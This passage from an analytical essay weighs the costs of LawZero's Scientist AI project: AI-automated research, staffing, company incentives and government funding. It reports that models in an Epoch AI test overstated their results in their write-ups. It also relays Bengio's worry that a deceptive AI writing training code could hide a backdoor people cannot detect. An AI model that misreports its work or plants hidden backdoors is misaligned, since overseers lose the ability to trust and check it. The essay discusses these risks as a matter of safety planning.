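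A test by Epoch AI is closer to LawZero's problem, because the AI models in it had to invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the models' methods with a recent human one they had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments using thousands of dollars of chip time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated both results, so a laboratory that relied on such models would need people to check their claims.

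This was one test with one target, and stronger models have come out since. LawZero already has its central idea, so it needs less invention than the test required. It still has to find a reliable way to sort data and make an unfamiliar objective work, and nobody has shown that AI can do that alone.

In the formula, AI mostly reduces S, the cost of staff. It does little to reduce F, because the final run needs the same chips whoever writes the code. AI could raise or lower the experiments multiple. It might identify bad ideas before anyone tests them, but OpenAI's researchers have used their agents to run more experiments, which increases the computing bill. Better AI could make LawZero more productive without making a full-scale model much cheaper.

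LawZero has another reason to be cautious about using commercial AI agents to write its training software. Bengio urges companies not to let untrusted AI design the next generation, because a deceptive system could hide a backdoor in code too complicated for people to check. The same danger would apply to LawZero's model, whose main selling point is honesty. LawZero would have to pay for careful inspection of the agents' work, which would reduce the saving.

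### Attention and staff

Bengio thinks companies lack attention for other approaches more than they lack money. He told 80,000 Hours that competition keeps them working on small improvements to the current recipe, and that it is hard to interest them in even a slightly different one. Anthropic's accounts support his point about money. In the first half of 2026, the company spent enough on research computing every nine days, on average, to pay for the ambitious proof of concept.

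A new method would still need researchers' attention, and the people who could develop it are the ones improving the old one. Wiblin gave the example of a company that diverts 20% of its staff to Scientist AI. If the project failed, the company could fall behind its main competitor, and the faster the field moves, the more the diversion would set it back. This suggests that a safety programme should spend part of its budget on making trials easy, as they already are for a guardrail, by providing working code, sorted data and tests that a small team inside a company could repeat in a few weeks.

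A developer that has already fallen behind its competitors has less to lose by changing course. Wiblin suggested that such a company might bet on a different method to overtake them, and Bengio found this plausible, though neither could name a likely candidate. Reflection AI roughly fits the description. By the formula, the $4.6 billion it has raised could pay for at most one full-scale attempt, and only if the company gave up its present plans.

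Another possible explanation for the companies' lack of interest is that Scientist AI would not be more capable than ordinary models. Wiblin suspected this because the companies would otherwise already be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand the proposal because he had not yet published the mathematics. He and his colleagues published it in July 2026, so his reply is weaker than it was in April. If developers remain uninterested after LawZero also publishes good experimental results, more money for further demonstrations would probably not change their minds.

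Hiring may limit LawZero before money does. Juijn and colleagues describe a severe shortage of AI talent and note that researchers have left universities largely to get more computing power. They therefore see a large computing budget as a recruitment tool as well as a research expense. If they are right, LawZero could not save money by hiring first and buying chips later, because few of the best candidates would join.

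### What governments could change

All these budgets apply only if a challenger must compete on the frontier developers' terms. Bengio would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced AI, under a treaty that stops any one of them from using it to dominate the rest. 80,000 Hours names Canada, the UK, the EU and Australia as middle powers that might overtake the leading companies by specialising in safety. If ten governments shared the $4 billion cost of a full-scale model, each would pay $400 million, nearly four times what Canada has promised LawZero. If costs grew 2.5-fold a year, each would have to pay $2.5 billion to match the frontier in two years.

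Limits on the largest training runs would reduce the budget a challenger needs. If a treaty stopped frontier costs from growing for one of those two years, matching the frontier would take $10 billion instead of $25 billion. With a two-year halt it would take $4 billion, or much less if better algorithms continued to reduce the cost of a given ability. A pause could therefore save a challenger more than any grant now under discussion would provide. But ARIA changed Safeguarded AI partly because it thought timely international agreement had become less likely, so a programme that needed a pause would be taking a large political risk.

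Governments could also require developers to use a monitor that meets a certain standard of honesty. Bengio thinks they hesitate to pass such rules because they fear giving foreign competitors an advantage, and that a demonstrably safe and capable system would make regulation much easier. If he is right, a proof of concept could be worth its cost even if no company adopted the method voluntarily. Under such a rule, every developer would have to pay to run a guardrail, so none would lose customers to a rival that went without one.
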